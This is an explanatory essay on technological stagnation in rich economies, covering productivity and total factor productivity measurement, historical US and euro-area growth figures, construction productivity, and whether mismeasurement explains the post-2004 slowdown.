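# Technological stagnation: the evidence of slowing productivity and the case for biological engineering as the next frontier

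## What technological stagnation means and how progress is measured

Technological stagnation is a slowdown of technological progress in the most advanced economies. Progress continues, but more slowly than at its peak, which most writers on the subject place somewhere between the late nineteenth century and about 1970. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, calculated in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018) that output per hour of work in the United States grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.0% a year from 2006 to 2016. The slowdown is puzzling because the number of people doing research grew several-fold over the same century. Some who accept that progress has slowed now look to biological engineering, the deliberate design or alteration of DNA, proteins, cells and organisms, for the next large gains.

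A difference of a percentage point or two in annual growth is trivial over one year but large over decades. An income that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years and multiplies about 3.4 times in 50, while one that grows by 1.4% a year takes 50 years to double.

The argument reached a wide public in 2011, when Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published a short book called *The Great Stagnation*, and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, published an essay called "The End of the Future". Thiel's most vivid evidence was travel. Ships, trains, cars and planes had raised speeds for centuries, and then, as The Week summarized the essay, people stopped moving faster. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, made the gloomiest forecast of the three, expecting ageing, debt, inequality and other "headwinds" to cut long-run growth to half or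 less of its historical rate. In Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), Cowen recalled predicting that the stagnation would end within twenty years, and judged that in the biomedical sciences it almost certainly already had. Thiel still held to the diagnosis in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, quoted in New Savanna (2025), but added that "it was never an absolute thesis".

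Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, was at first sceptical that technological progress had slowed. One popular thought experiment asks people to remove every screen from a room and then say how they know it is not 1973. Crawford objected, in The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation*, that anyone who subtracts the progress will find stagnation in what remains. He changed his mind while drawing up a timeline of major inventions. By his reckoning, new technology transformed manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine and communications at the same time between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. Since 1970 he finds a comparable transformation only in computing and communications. This is more a judgement than a measurement, since Crawford has to decide what counts as a revolution (container shipping and genetic engineering narrowly fail to qualify), but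 it answers the complaint that pessimists ignore computers.

### What the claim does not cover

Living standards can keep rising while technological progress slows. Even in 2006–2016, the weakest period in Gordon's figures, US output per person grew by 0.35% a year. Income growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to technology. Annual growth in output per person was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2006–2016 than in 1970–2006. Slower growth in output per hour accounts for about 0.8 points of the drop, and the rest came from a fall in hours worked per person, largely because baby boomers were retiring. Most people's incomes also depend on how a country divides its total income, so they don't measure invention. In one series that Gordon cites, the real income of the bottom 90% of American taxpayers fell slightly between 1970 and 2014, and in another, for individual adults, it rose by 0.8% a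 year.

The claim of stagnation is about countries at the technological frontier, meaning those already using the best methods available anywhere. Poorer countries can grow quickly by copying those methods, but countries at the frontier have to wait for new ones. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, illustrate the difference by contrasting a cure for cancer with Chinese firms adopting standard accounting. World output was growing by 3–4% a year while growth in rich economies slowed, and most of the difference came from this kind of catch-up. They also note that China's leaders had to work out for themselves how to reform without losing control, and that few if any of their Western advisers had outlined the path they took, so copying can require some invention too.

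Science might flourish while productivity stagnates, because productivity rises when people put an idea to use, which may happen long after its discovery or never. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine of 1485 had no practical effect, whereas a heavier plough, as Cowen and Southwood point out, fed much of medieval northern Europe. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation* takes roughly this position. It accepts that productivity and GDP growth have slowed, but denies that technology slowed across the board in 1970 or at any other time, and points to steady gains in solar panels, batteries and single-cell sequencing. If that is right, the problem may lie in how research reaches the rest of the economy. This is a good objection to calling the stagnation "great", though growth has still slowed.

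Technological stagnation is most easily confused with "secular stagnation", a term the economist Alvin Hansen coined in the 1930s and Lawrence Summers revived in 2013. Secular stagnation is a chronic shortage of demand in which people want to save more than firms want to invest, even at very low interest rates, so the economy produces less than it could. Technological stagnation, by contrast, concerns how fast the economy's potential output grows. Government spending can fill a gap in demand without any new technology. The two problems can occur together, and *Debt Supercycle Versus Secular Stagnation* (Rogoff, 2024) describes an influential outlook that combined slow productivity growth, ageing populations and ultra-low interest rates. Technological stagnation also weakens demand, because firms with few new technologies to exploit have less reason to invest.

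### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

The usual reason for using economic statistics to measure technological progress is that progress should make people richer, and wealth is easier to measure than progress. Thiel gave this reason in his 2011 essay, in a passage that Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes. He took weak growth as a sign of weak technological progress, though he allowed that other factors could interfere. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he was also willing to accept indicators such as plane speeds or cancer cures, provided that somebody can measure them. But such indicators can't be added together. Planes stopped getting faster while computer chips improved enormously, and judging overall progress across the two requires a common unit, such as the prices people pay.

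The simplest economic measure is labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but it also rises when an employer buys each worker a second machine of the same type. Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) to try to separate these two effects. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital includes equipment, buildings and software. The method comes from a 1957 paper by Robert Solow, and *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) sets out the derivation.

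Let Q be output, K capital and H hours worked. Solow assumed that

Q = A × f(K, H)

where f describes how capital and labour combine, and A is a multiplier that raises the output of any given combination. A is TFP. For small changes, the equation turns into one about growth rates:

growth of Q = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of H

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%. No one can observe α directly. But if markets are competitive, the owners of capital earn what their capital adds to output, and α equals capital's share of national income, which statisticians can look up. The weight on hours is 1 − α if doubling both inputs exactly doubles output. Subtracting the growth of H from both sides gives the identity on which most of the debate rests:

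labour productivity growth = TFP growth + α × growth of capital per hour

Economists call growth in capital per hour "capital deepening". Suppose labour productivity grows by 2.5% a year and capital per hour by 4.5%, and capital's share is one third. Capital deepening then accounts for a third of 4.5%, or 1.5 percentage points, of labour productivity growth, and the remaining 1 percentage point is TFP growth.

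For official US figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* also attributes part of labour productivity growth to changes in who is working, since an hour from an experienced engineer adds more than an hour from a trainee. If such changes raised the quality of the average hour by 0.3% a year in the example, they would contribute 0.2 points to labour productivity growth, because labour's share is two-thirds, and TFP growth would be 0.8%.

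The split does not fully separate technology from investment. Better technology makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it, and some of the 1.5 points of capital deepening would not have happened without TFP growth. The 1% figure is therefore too low as a measure of technology's whole contribution.

### What the residual contains

Statisticians don't measure A directly. They measure output, hours, capital and income shares, and calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that growth in the inputs doesn't account for. Any error in those measurements therefore ends up in TFP growth. If capital per hour in the example had really grown by 3.6% rather than 4.5%, TFP growth would be 1.3%, nearly a third higher, even though technology was the same. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956, and Hulten agrees, listing measurement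 error, omitted variables and a badly specified model among its unwanted components.

Some real gains in TFP do not come from new technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more efficient uses. For example, a badly run firm that adopts a twenty-year-old management practice raises TFP without any new knowledge. Recessions also distort the figures. Machines stand idle but still count as capital, so TFP falls even though no technology has been lost. To correct for this, John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes utilization-adjusted TFP, which accounts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

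The measure also misses some technological progress because it counts it as capital or labour. Cowen and Southwood give the example of a hospital that buys augmented-reality glasses for its surgeons, which counts as capital, and of a new painkiller that lets people go back to work, which counts as more labour. Cowen noted in the Marginal Revolution post that the same would happen with the Covid vaccines, because the accounts would record people returning to their jobs largely as extra inputs, even though a scientific advance had made their return possible. This matters a good deal for any argument about medicine, whose main product is health rather than cheaper output. The Bureau also treats research and development as a form of capital, and so credits part of its effect to investment.

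Cowen and Southwood defend TFP by arguing that if it always misses the same fraction of technical progress, a fall in TFP growth still indicates a fall in progress. They concede that the fraction may have changed as education has expanded and capital has shifted from machinery towards software and other intangibles. Output gains in one year may also come from discoveries made decades before, so TFP is much better evidence about decades than about single years.

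### From one industry to the whole economy

Judging whether progress in one field could end stagnation requires estimating how much it would add to economic growth. The standard rule is Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Under this rule, the gain to the economy equals an industry's productivity gain multiplied by the industry's share of the economy. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) defines that share as the industry's sales divided by GDP. Sales include those to other firms as well as to consumers, so the shares of all industries add up to more than one.

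An industry with sales worth 5% of GDP that raises its productivity by 2% a year adds 0.1 percentage points to national TFP growth. To add 1.1 points, the difference between 1.4% and 2.5%, it would have to raise its productivity by 22% every year.

The rule holds for small changes in a competitive economy but can fail badly for large ones. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, yet losing a large part of the electricity supply would do more damage than losing a similar part of Walmart. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) recounts that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, because buyers had few substitutes and paid more for less oil. Allowing for that change raises the estimated damage of the oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

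For improvements in productivity, the correction usually makes the estimated effect smaller. When an industry improves quickly, its products get cheaper. Unless customers buy much more of them, the industry's share of spending shrinks, and each further improvement adds less to overall productivity growth. Spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

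A technology that spreads to many industries is not limited by any one industry's share of the economy. Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for one that spreads widely, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity is the textbook example. Its use spread from lighting to factories, homes and railways; generators and motors improved for decades; and manufacturers redesigned whole plants around the electric motor. A drug that cures one disease does not spread across industries in this way, though it may be worth more to its patients than any motor.

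Cowen and Southwood's looser definition, a breakthrough on which many later ones build, covers language, fire and the printing press. The looseness is a problem because, as Nintil complains, people asked to list such technologies give different answers. Some historians doubt that single breakthroughs matter so much. Watchmaking and the building of sturdy ships both became far more efficient during the Industrial Revolution, though neither had much to do with coal or steam.

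## Productivity growth since the nineteenth century

In the United States, productivity growth sped up in the early twentieth century, stayed high until about 1970 and then slowed, with one recovery between about 1995 and 2004. The table compares US productivity growth with that of the countries that now form most of the euro area. All figures come from Bergeaud (2024), *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, and each series runs from 1890 to 2022.

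| Average annual growth, % | US labour productivity | US TFP | US GDP per person | Euro-area labour productivity | Euro-area TFP | Euro-area GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1913 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1913–1950 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1950–1975 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 1975–1995 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1995–2005 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
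| 2005–2022 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Labour productivity growth here is TFP growth plus capital deepening, and growth in GDP per person is GDP growth minus population growth, so either figure may be off by about 0.1 because of rounding.

American labour productivity grew twice as fast between 1913 and 1950 as it had before the First World War. Capital deepening added half a percentage point in both periods, so the whole acceleration came from TFP. In those decades factories took up electric motors and the assembly line, and better combustion engines sped up transport. Growth was still high from 1950 to 1975, then roughly halved over the next twenty years. It recovered while businesses were adopting computers and the internet, and after 2005 it fell to the lowest rate in the American columns. (It has since picked up: the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts labour productivity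 growth at 2.1% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026.)

A smoothed trend, which doesn't depend on where the periods begin and end, follows the same pattern. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, Gordon estimated that trend growth in output per hour was 2.75% a year in early 1962, 1.25% in late 1979 and 2.45% in 2002.

GDP per person grew by about 2% a year in every period until 2005, so it does not show the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. Changes in hours worked per person offset the changes in productivity growth. Between 1913 and 1950 output per hour grew by 3.0% a year, but hours per worker fell by 1.0% a year, so Americans took a third of the gain as shorter working time. Between 1975 and 1995 output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year, but GDP per person still grew by about 2% because the share of the population in work rose by 0.7% a year. That share cannot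 rise indefinitely, and when it stopped rising after 2005, growth in GDP per person fell to 0.9% a year.

### How economists date the breaks

Quarterly productivity growth varies too much for anyone to identify a change of trend by eye with much confidence. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, used a test devised by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. The test assumes that average growth is constant between breaks and finds the dates at which splitting the series most improves the fit. The researcher then calculates how often a series with no break would produce an equally large improvement by chance.

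With data from 1947 onwards, Fernald found a break in productivity growth in the second quarter of 1973. For the years after that, he found a speed-up in the mid-1990s and a slowdown in the mid-2000s, and rejected the hypothesis of no breaks at the 5% level or better. The exact dates depend on the data. Statisticians can measure national output by adding up either spending or incomes, which should give the same total but don't quite. Spending data put the speed-up in the second quarter of 1997 and the slowdown at the end of 2003, while income data put them in the third quarter of 1995 and the first quarter of 2006. Data on utilization-adjusted TFP put the slowdown in early 2005.

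The date of the second slowdown is uncertain by about two years, but every estimate falls before the recession that began at the end of 2007. Fernald also cites James Kahn and Robert Rich, who used a different method and modeled the economy as switching between fast-growth and slow-growth regimes. By early 2005, their model gave a probability close to one that the United States was in the slow regime.

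The main reason to doubt that the financial crisis caused the slowdown is the timing. Productivity grew about as slowly in the four years before the recession as in the six years after it started. Fernald adds that productivity behaved much the same during this recession as in the nine between 1953 and 2001. TFP dropped by about 5% as firms left workers and machines underused, then bounced back. The slowdown came from the three-quarters of the economy outside housing, finance and natural resources, the industries at the centre of the boom. Most of it was in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it. The pattern was not markedly different in states where house prices soared and crashed.

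This is good evidence for the United States, though few people saw it at the time. Until a revision in 2010, official data showed productivity rising strongly throughout the recession, and almost every revision after 2005 lowered the earlier figures. The choice of periods can also hide when the slowdown began. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averages growth between business-cycle peaks. By its figures, TFP in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 0.9% a year in 1990–2000, 1.3% in 2000–2007 and 0.6% in 2007–2019. The slowdown seems to start with the crisis because the 2000–2007 period combines the last years of the boom with the first years of the slowdown.

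### Western Europe and Japan

Western Europe grew much faster than the United States after the Second World War, but most of the difference was catch-up. In 1950 European productivity was far below the American level, and European firms could raise it by adopting machines and methods that American firms had developed in the 1930s and during the war. This transfer is visible in patents filed in France and Germany, where Bergeaud finds that American owners' share rose from below 10% to about 25% in the years just after the war, with IBM, General Electric and DuPont among the largest filers. Reconstruction also helped, since new factories had better equipment than the destroyed ones they replaced. Education contributed too, because the average European had only about 70% as much schooling as the average American and so had room to catch up.

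Euro-area labour productivity growth fell by 2.6 percentage points between 1950–1975 and 1975–1995, while American growth fell by 1.1 points. If American growth represents growth at the frontier, then roughly the remaining 1.5 points, more than half of Europe's slowdown, came from the end of catch-up, as Europe ran out of things to copy. By 1995 the euro area had caught up, producing $47.10 of output per hour worked, compared with $46.60 in the United States, in 2015 dollars. Comparing Europe's post-war growth with its growth now therefore greatly overstates the slowdown at the frontier.

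Most rich countries went through the same sequence at different times. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat studied 13 of them in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* and found one large wave of productivity growth, which reached the United States between the wars and the others after 1945, and a smaller wave from information technology. According to the Banque de France (2015), rebuilding and American technology brought the first wave to Japan after the war, but the second apparently never reached Japan or most of continental Europe.

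The evidence conflicts on whether Europe missed the second wave. In Bergeaud's figures, euro-area TFP growth fell to 0.8% a year in 1995–2005 while American growth rose to 1.7%, and by 2019 American output per hour was 18% higher than the euro area's. But *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) found that TFP growth in Germany and France sped up after 1995, much as it did in the United States. Labour productivity growth still slowed in the two European countries, because capital contributed less in Germany and changes in the workforce contributed less in France. Differences in coverage probably explain part of the conflict. Bergeaud's figures include Italy and Spain, where TFP was falling, and cover the whole economy, while Fernald and colleagues leave out government, education, health and real estate. They also warn that successive editions of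 the main European industry dataset produce different estimates for these years.

Economists disagree less about what followed. From 2007 to 2019, TFP growth was close to zero or negative in all six countries that Fernald and colleagues studied: the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Slower TFP growth itself reduces investment, so they measured capital relative to output rather than hours, which removes most of that effect. They found that capital, measured this way, added nothing to the slowdown.

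The timing of Europe's slowdown doesn't show whether the crisis or an earlier change of trend caused it. If American firms reached the limits of information technology around 2005, European firms would have felt the effect a few years later, which is also when the crisis struck. *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?* (Fernald and Inklaar, 2020) provides some evidence for the earlier change, reporting that trend TFP growth in Europe was already low just before the crisis. Fernald and colleagues attribute the slowdown mostly to a shared slowing of trend but allow that the crisis may have worsened it in some countries.

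### Construction against manufacturing and computing

National averages hide large differences between industries. US manufacturing produced more than nine times as much per worker in 2020 as in 1950. In construction, output per worker rose faster than in the rest of the economy through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then began to fall. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) calculate in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* that construction output per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970.

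Construction's capital stock grew 7.8-fold after 1950, against 6.5-fold for the economy as a whole, so a lack of machinery is unlikely to explain the industry's weak productivity growth. The price index is a more likely explanation. Statisticians estimate how much was built by dividing spending on buildings by an index of construction prices. Until 1969 that index rose at the same rate as prices in general, about 2.4% a year. From 1970 it rose by 5.5% a year, against 3.4% for prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the general index instead, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity in the whole economy. Either builders became less efficient, which would push up their prices, or the index doesn't fully account for improvements in what they build.

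Counting houses avoids the price index. Builders of single-family homes completed an average of 2.63 homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. For flats the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. Houses have also grown, from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020, so square feet of single-family housing per employee rose by about 0.5% a year after 1990, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy. Floor area leaves out better insulation and wiring, so the count doesn't prove that builders have got worse at building, but it makes it unlikely that their productivity has kept up with the rest of the economy.

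The decline is uneven across the industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) covers four kinds of building, which employ about an eighth of construction workers. Between 2007 and 2019, productivity fell in both kinds of housing, hardly changed in roads and bridges, and rose in industrial buildings. These figures leave out subcontractors' hours, and including them usually lowers measured growth. The decline also extends beyond the United States. Output per construction worker fell in 16 of the 29 countries with OECD data for 1996–2019.

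Construction's sales equal about 9% of American GDP. If the industry's labour productivity had risen by 1% a year after 1970 instead of falling by 1%, national productivity growth would have been 0.18 percentage points higher each year (2 × 0.09). After fifty years, the economy would have been about 10% more productive, which is a large effect for a single industry. But 0.18 points is less than a fifth of the one-point drop in American labour productivity growth between 1950–1975 and the years since.

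Computing raised productivity growth even outside the firms that make computers. In Fernald's industry data, firms that use information technology intensively had their largest TFP gains in the early 2000s, after spending on the technology had slowed. The delay suggests that much of the benefit came from reorganizing businesses around the new machines. Firms had made the easiest of those gains by the middle of the decade.

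Productivity growth came from a wider range of industries before the Second World War. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) divides American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 among 38 sectors. The industries behind famous inventions, such as electricity and the combustion engine, contributed just under 40% of that growth. Much of the rest came from industries such as farming and food processing, and at times from construction.

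### Speed, energy and life expectancy

Physical measures don't need a price index, so they appeal to people who distrust economic statistics. But each covers only a small part of what technology does.

Thiel's favourite example of stagnation is travel speed. Passengers travel no faster today than they did fifty years ago, as The Roots of Progress points out, and slightly slower if one counts the loss of Concorde, which first flew in 1969 and retired in 2003. Speed alone doesn't show whether aviation has stood still, because it leaves out fares, safety and fuel use. Concorde is an awkward case for both sides of the stagnation debate, since engineers had solved the technical problem but the aircraft never made much money.

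Energy use per person is harder to interpret, because energy is an input. American oil consumption rose from 4.7 barrels per person in 1920 to 15.7 in 1950, while productivity grew at its fastest rate on record. In the euro area, Bergeaud shows oil use and GDP rising together until the first oil crisis in 1973, then diverging as oil use per person began to fall. This timing fits the view that abundant energy drives progress, but oil use also fell because machines became more efficient, manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy, and power stations switched to gas and nuclear fuel. An engine that does the same work on half the fuel is technological progress, yet it reduces energy use per person.

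Life expectancy comes closest to measuring something people want for its own sake, and GDP largely misses it. In the United States it rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 68 in 1950 and 77 in 2000, so the gain in the second half of the century was less than half that in the first. Part of the slowdown is arithmetic, because saving an infant raises the average far more than saving a 75-year-old. According to a review in Books and Ideas, 180 of every 1,000 American infants died in 1900. If all of them had lived to 60, average life expectancy would have been almost eleven years higher, but a country can make that gain only once. The review credits the early gain to better urban sanitation and personal hygiene after 1910, decades before effective antibiotics, so medicine was not the main cause.

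### Was the mid-century the exception?

Gordon (1999), in *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870*, suggested that slow growth may be normal and that the surge between 1913 and 1972 needs explaining. This is the best objection to judging later decades by those before 1973, a standard Gordon did much to establish. With simple measures of hours and capital, TFP grew by 0.6% a year in 1871–1891 and 2.35% in 1950–1964, before falling back to 0.7% in 1988–1996.

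The simple measures don't account for workers becoming better educated or for firms shifting from buildings to equipment. Firms also kept trucks and tractors running during the Depression and the war, while the measures assume they were scrapped on schedule. Correcting for these problems flattens the early part of the wave and leaves a sharper peak after 1950. Other researchers, using different corrections, put the peak at a different time.

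| Annual US TFP growth, % | Early period | Fastest period | Late period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon (1999), simple inputs | 0.6 (1871–1891) | 2.35 (1950–1964) | 0.7 (1988–1996) |
| Gordon (1999), corrected inputs | 0.2 (1871–1891) | 1.7–1.8 (1950–1972) | 0.2–0.3 (1979–1996) |
| Gordon (2016), quoted in Bakker and colleagues | 0.5 (1890–1920) | 1.9 (1920–1970) | 0.6 (1970–2014) |
| Bakker and colleagues | 1.3 (1899–1941) | 2.2 (1960–1973) | not covered |
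| Bergeaud | 1.0 (1890–1913) | 2.5 (1913–1950) | 0.6 (2005–2022) |

Much of the disagreement over early total factor productivity (TFP) growth concerns education. John Kendrick, whose 1961 figures underlie most work on the period, estimated that improvements in the workforce raised labour quality by about 0.3% a year between 1899 and 1941. Bakker and colleagues put the increase at 0.8%. This leaves less growth to attribute to TFP, so they estimate that TFP grew 1.3% a year rather than Kendrick's 1.7%. They also reject the historian Alexander Field's well-known claim that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century. The evidence is thinner still for the years before 1913, and Gordon's 1999 correction for labour quality in that period is an extrapolation. The early baseline is uncertain by about half a percentage point, which is as large as some of the differences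 measured against it.

Whether productivity growth has slowed, and by how much, therefore depends heavily on the starting date. In Bergeaud's figures, American TFP grew by an average of 1.0% a year over 1975–2022. Growth fell by 0.7 percentage points if the comparison starts in 1950 and by 1.2 points if it starts in 1913, but it did not fall relative to 1890–1913. In Gordon's 2016 figures, TFP grew slightly faster after 1970 than before 1920.

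Labour productivity is more reliable for the early years, because it requires no estimate of schooling or the capital stock. Bergeaud's and Gordon's figures both imply that it grew by about 1.5% a year before the mid-century surge. The average for 1975–2022 was only slightly lower, at 1.3%, which supports the objection to the claim that growth since the 1970s has been abnormally slow by the standards of the past 130 years. The objection is much weaker for the years after 2005, when growth was 1.0%, a third below the pre-1913 rate. A return to the old rate would also be puzzling, because the United States before 1913 had only a tiny fraction of today's researchers.

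## Whether the slowdown is an error of measurement

All the growth rates above depend on official estimates of output, which may miss much of what recent technology has produced. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map and an alarm clock, and many of the services people use on it are free. If unrecorded gains of this kind grew quickly after 2004, productivity growth may have slowed less than the official estimates indicate, or not at all.

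Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and a colleague of Gordon's at Northwestern, argues more broadly in City Journal that growth in income per person is a poor gauge of technology, because many of the best inventions are cheap. Aspirin, light bulbs, chlorinated water and contact lenses had little effect on the national accounts, though few people would want to live without them. The accounts also leave out the value of longer life and of leisure, which technology has made far more enjoyable, and they would leave out most of the benefit if remote work ended the daily commute. Mokyr likens complaining that planes fly no faster to complaining in 1890 that technology couldn't make horses run faster.

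Mokyr is right that GDP leaves out much of what inventions are worth. But several of these examples date from before the First World War, so GDP was already undercounting cheap inventions when measured growth was fast.

### How a price index turns spending into output

The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates real American GDP by adding up the dollar value of everything sold and adjusting it for inflation. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2017) explains that if the statistics overstate inflation by one percentage point, they understate growth in output, and therefore in productivity, by one point.

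Suppose a firm sells 1,000 laptops at $1,000 each, and the next year the same workers make 1,000 better ones that sell for $1,030 each. Sales rise by 3%. If the new model is worth 5% more to buyers, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 2% (1.03 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.98), and real output has risen by 5%. But if statisticians credit the new model with an improvement of only 2%, they will record a 1% rise in prices and a 2% rise in real output, which understates productivity growth by three percentage points.

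For some products, statisticians value quality with a "hedonic" regression, which compares many models to estimate how much buyers pay for extra memory or a faster processor. The method can miss improvements that don't appear in a list of specifications. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) cites a comparison in which estimated prices for computer processors between 2000 and 2013 fell more than 20 percentage points a year faster when researchers judged quality by performance tests instead of technical features. From 2010 the official price index for personal computers fell no faster than the average price of a computer, which would mean computers had stopped improving.

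New products cause a similar problem. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by around 80%. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, which the Senate had appointed to review inflation statistics, put the bias from new goods and unrecorded quality gains at 0.5% a year or more.

Official figures almost certainly miss some growth. But this error can explain the slowdown only if it grew after the slowdown began, because a constant error would lower measured growth equally before and after. In the data that Byrne and colleagues use, labour productivity growth in American business fell from 3.26% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.44% in 2004–2014. For error to explain the whole fall, the growth missed each year would have to have risen by 1.8 percentage points.

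### Prices of information technology

Byrne and colleagues replaced the official price indexes for information technology with alternatives based on detailed research on particular products, and recalculated productivity. Officially, the prices firms paid for this technology fell by 6.1% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.4% a year in 2004–2014. In the more cautious of their two alternative indexes, prices fell by 9.2% and 4.4% a year. By that measure, the official index understated the decline by about three percentage points a year in both periods.

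The error for computers alone grew from 8 points a year to 12. But American output includes only domestic production, and by then most computers were imported. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so the larger error applied to a much smaller industry.

Byrne and colleagues also made rougher corrections for software and specialized equipment, and counted spending on activities such as training and reorganization as investment. Together the corrections add 0.49 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth before 2004 but only 0.18 points after, so they make the slowdown larger. They hardly change the slowdown in TFP, because counting computers as better raises the measured output of the firms that make them but also the measured capital of the firms that use them, and the two effects roughly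 cancel.

Some smaller errors did hide growth after 2004. Fracking, faster internet connections and online shopping all added a little more than the figures show. In the decade before, American firms had switched to cheaper foreign suppliers, many of them in China, and the price indexes did not capture the saving. That made imports look smaller than they were and inflated American output growth by about 0.1 points a year. Correcting all these errors narrows the slowdown by about 0.2 points.

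This work is weakest on software and specialized equipment, which are very hard to price and made up about two-thirds of information technology investment after 2004. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $1 million in 2008 to $1,000 in 2015, yet official producer prices for most specialized electronics had risen since the late 1990s. Byrne and colleagues therefore tested an extreme case in which software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than recorded, but only after 2004. This adjustment added just 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth.

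Productivity growth also slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, including retail, wholesale and most of manufacturing. Poorly measured industries contributed more to TFP growth in 2007–2013 than in the preceding few years, which is hard to reconcile with a growing measurement error in services.

### The missing $2.7 trillion

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated that American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if labour productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. He compared this gap with estimates of the internet's "consumer surplus", the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

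Estimates from households' demand for broadband came to at most $132 billion a year. Valuing the time people spend online gave a much larger figure. Syverson generously priced every hour outside work and personal care, almost 11 hours a day, at the average after-tax wage. The resulting estimate of new surplus since 2004 was $842 billion, still less than a third of the gap.

The digital industries were also too small to account for the missing output. They made up 7.7% of GDP in 2004. To supply all the missing output, their real output would have had to grow almost fivefold by 2015, but official statistics put the growth at 64%. Their output per worker would have had to rise by 363%. In durable goods manufacturing, which had the fastest productivity growth of any major sector during the boom of 1995–2004, output per worker rose by 83% in those years.

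If firms were paying people to build products and then giving the products away, national income should exceed national spending. It did after 2004, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and the income that grew was profits rather than wages.

Labour productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 OECD countries that Syverson examined, by an average of 1.2 percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2005–2014. If the statistics were missing digital gains, the most digital countries should show the largest slowdowns. Syverson found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and the share of households with broadband, and no statistically significant one with the digital industries' share of output. With only about 25 countries in each comparison, he could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

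Profits booked abroad also can't explain a slowdown in almost every rich country, Ireland included. An American company can assign its patents to an Irish subsidiary, so that the income they earn counts towards Irish GDP instead of American GDP. As this practice spreads, it lowers measured productivity growth in the United States, but it does so by moving output from one country's accounts to another's.

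### What free services are worth

National accountants deliberately leave most free digital services out of household consumption. They treat Facebook and Google as sellers of advertising, and advertising as a business cost of the firms that buy it. Byrne and colleagues defend this by comparing time on Facebook with parents playing football with their children. The family buys the ball, which GDP includes, and supplies the time, which GDP leaves out. Statisticians could treat watching advertisements as payment, but doing so for all free media would raise American GDP by only about 0.5% and barely change its growth.

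This is reasonable for measuring how productive firms are. It is much less satisfactory for measuring how fast life is improving, because GDP can fall when a free product replaces a paid one. People took 80 billion photographs in 2000 at about 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2021 at almost no cost, while sales of film and cameras collapsed.

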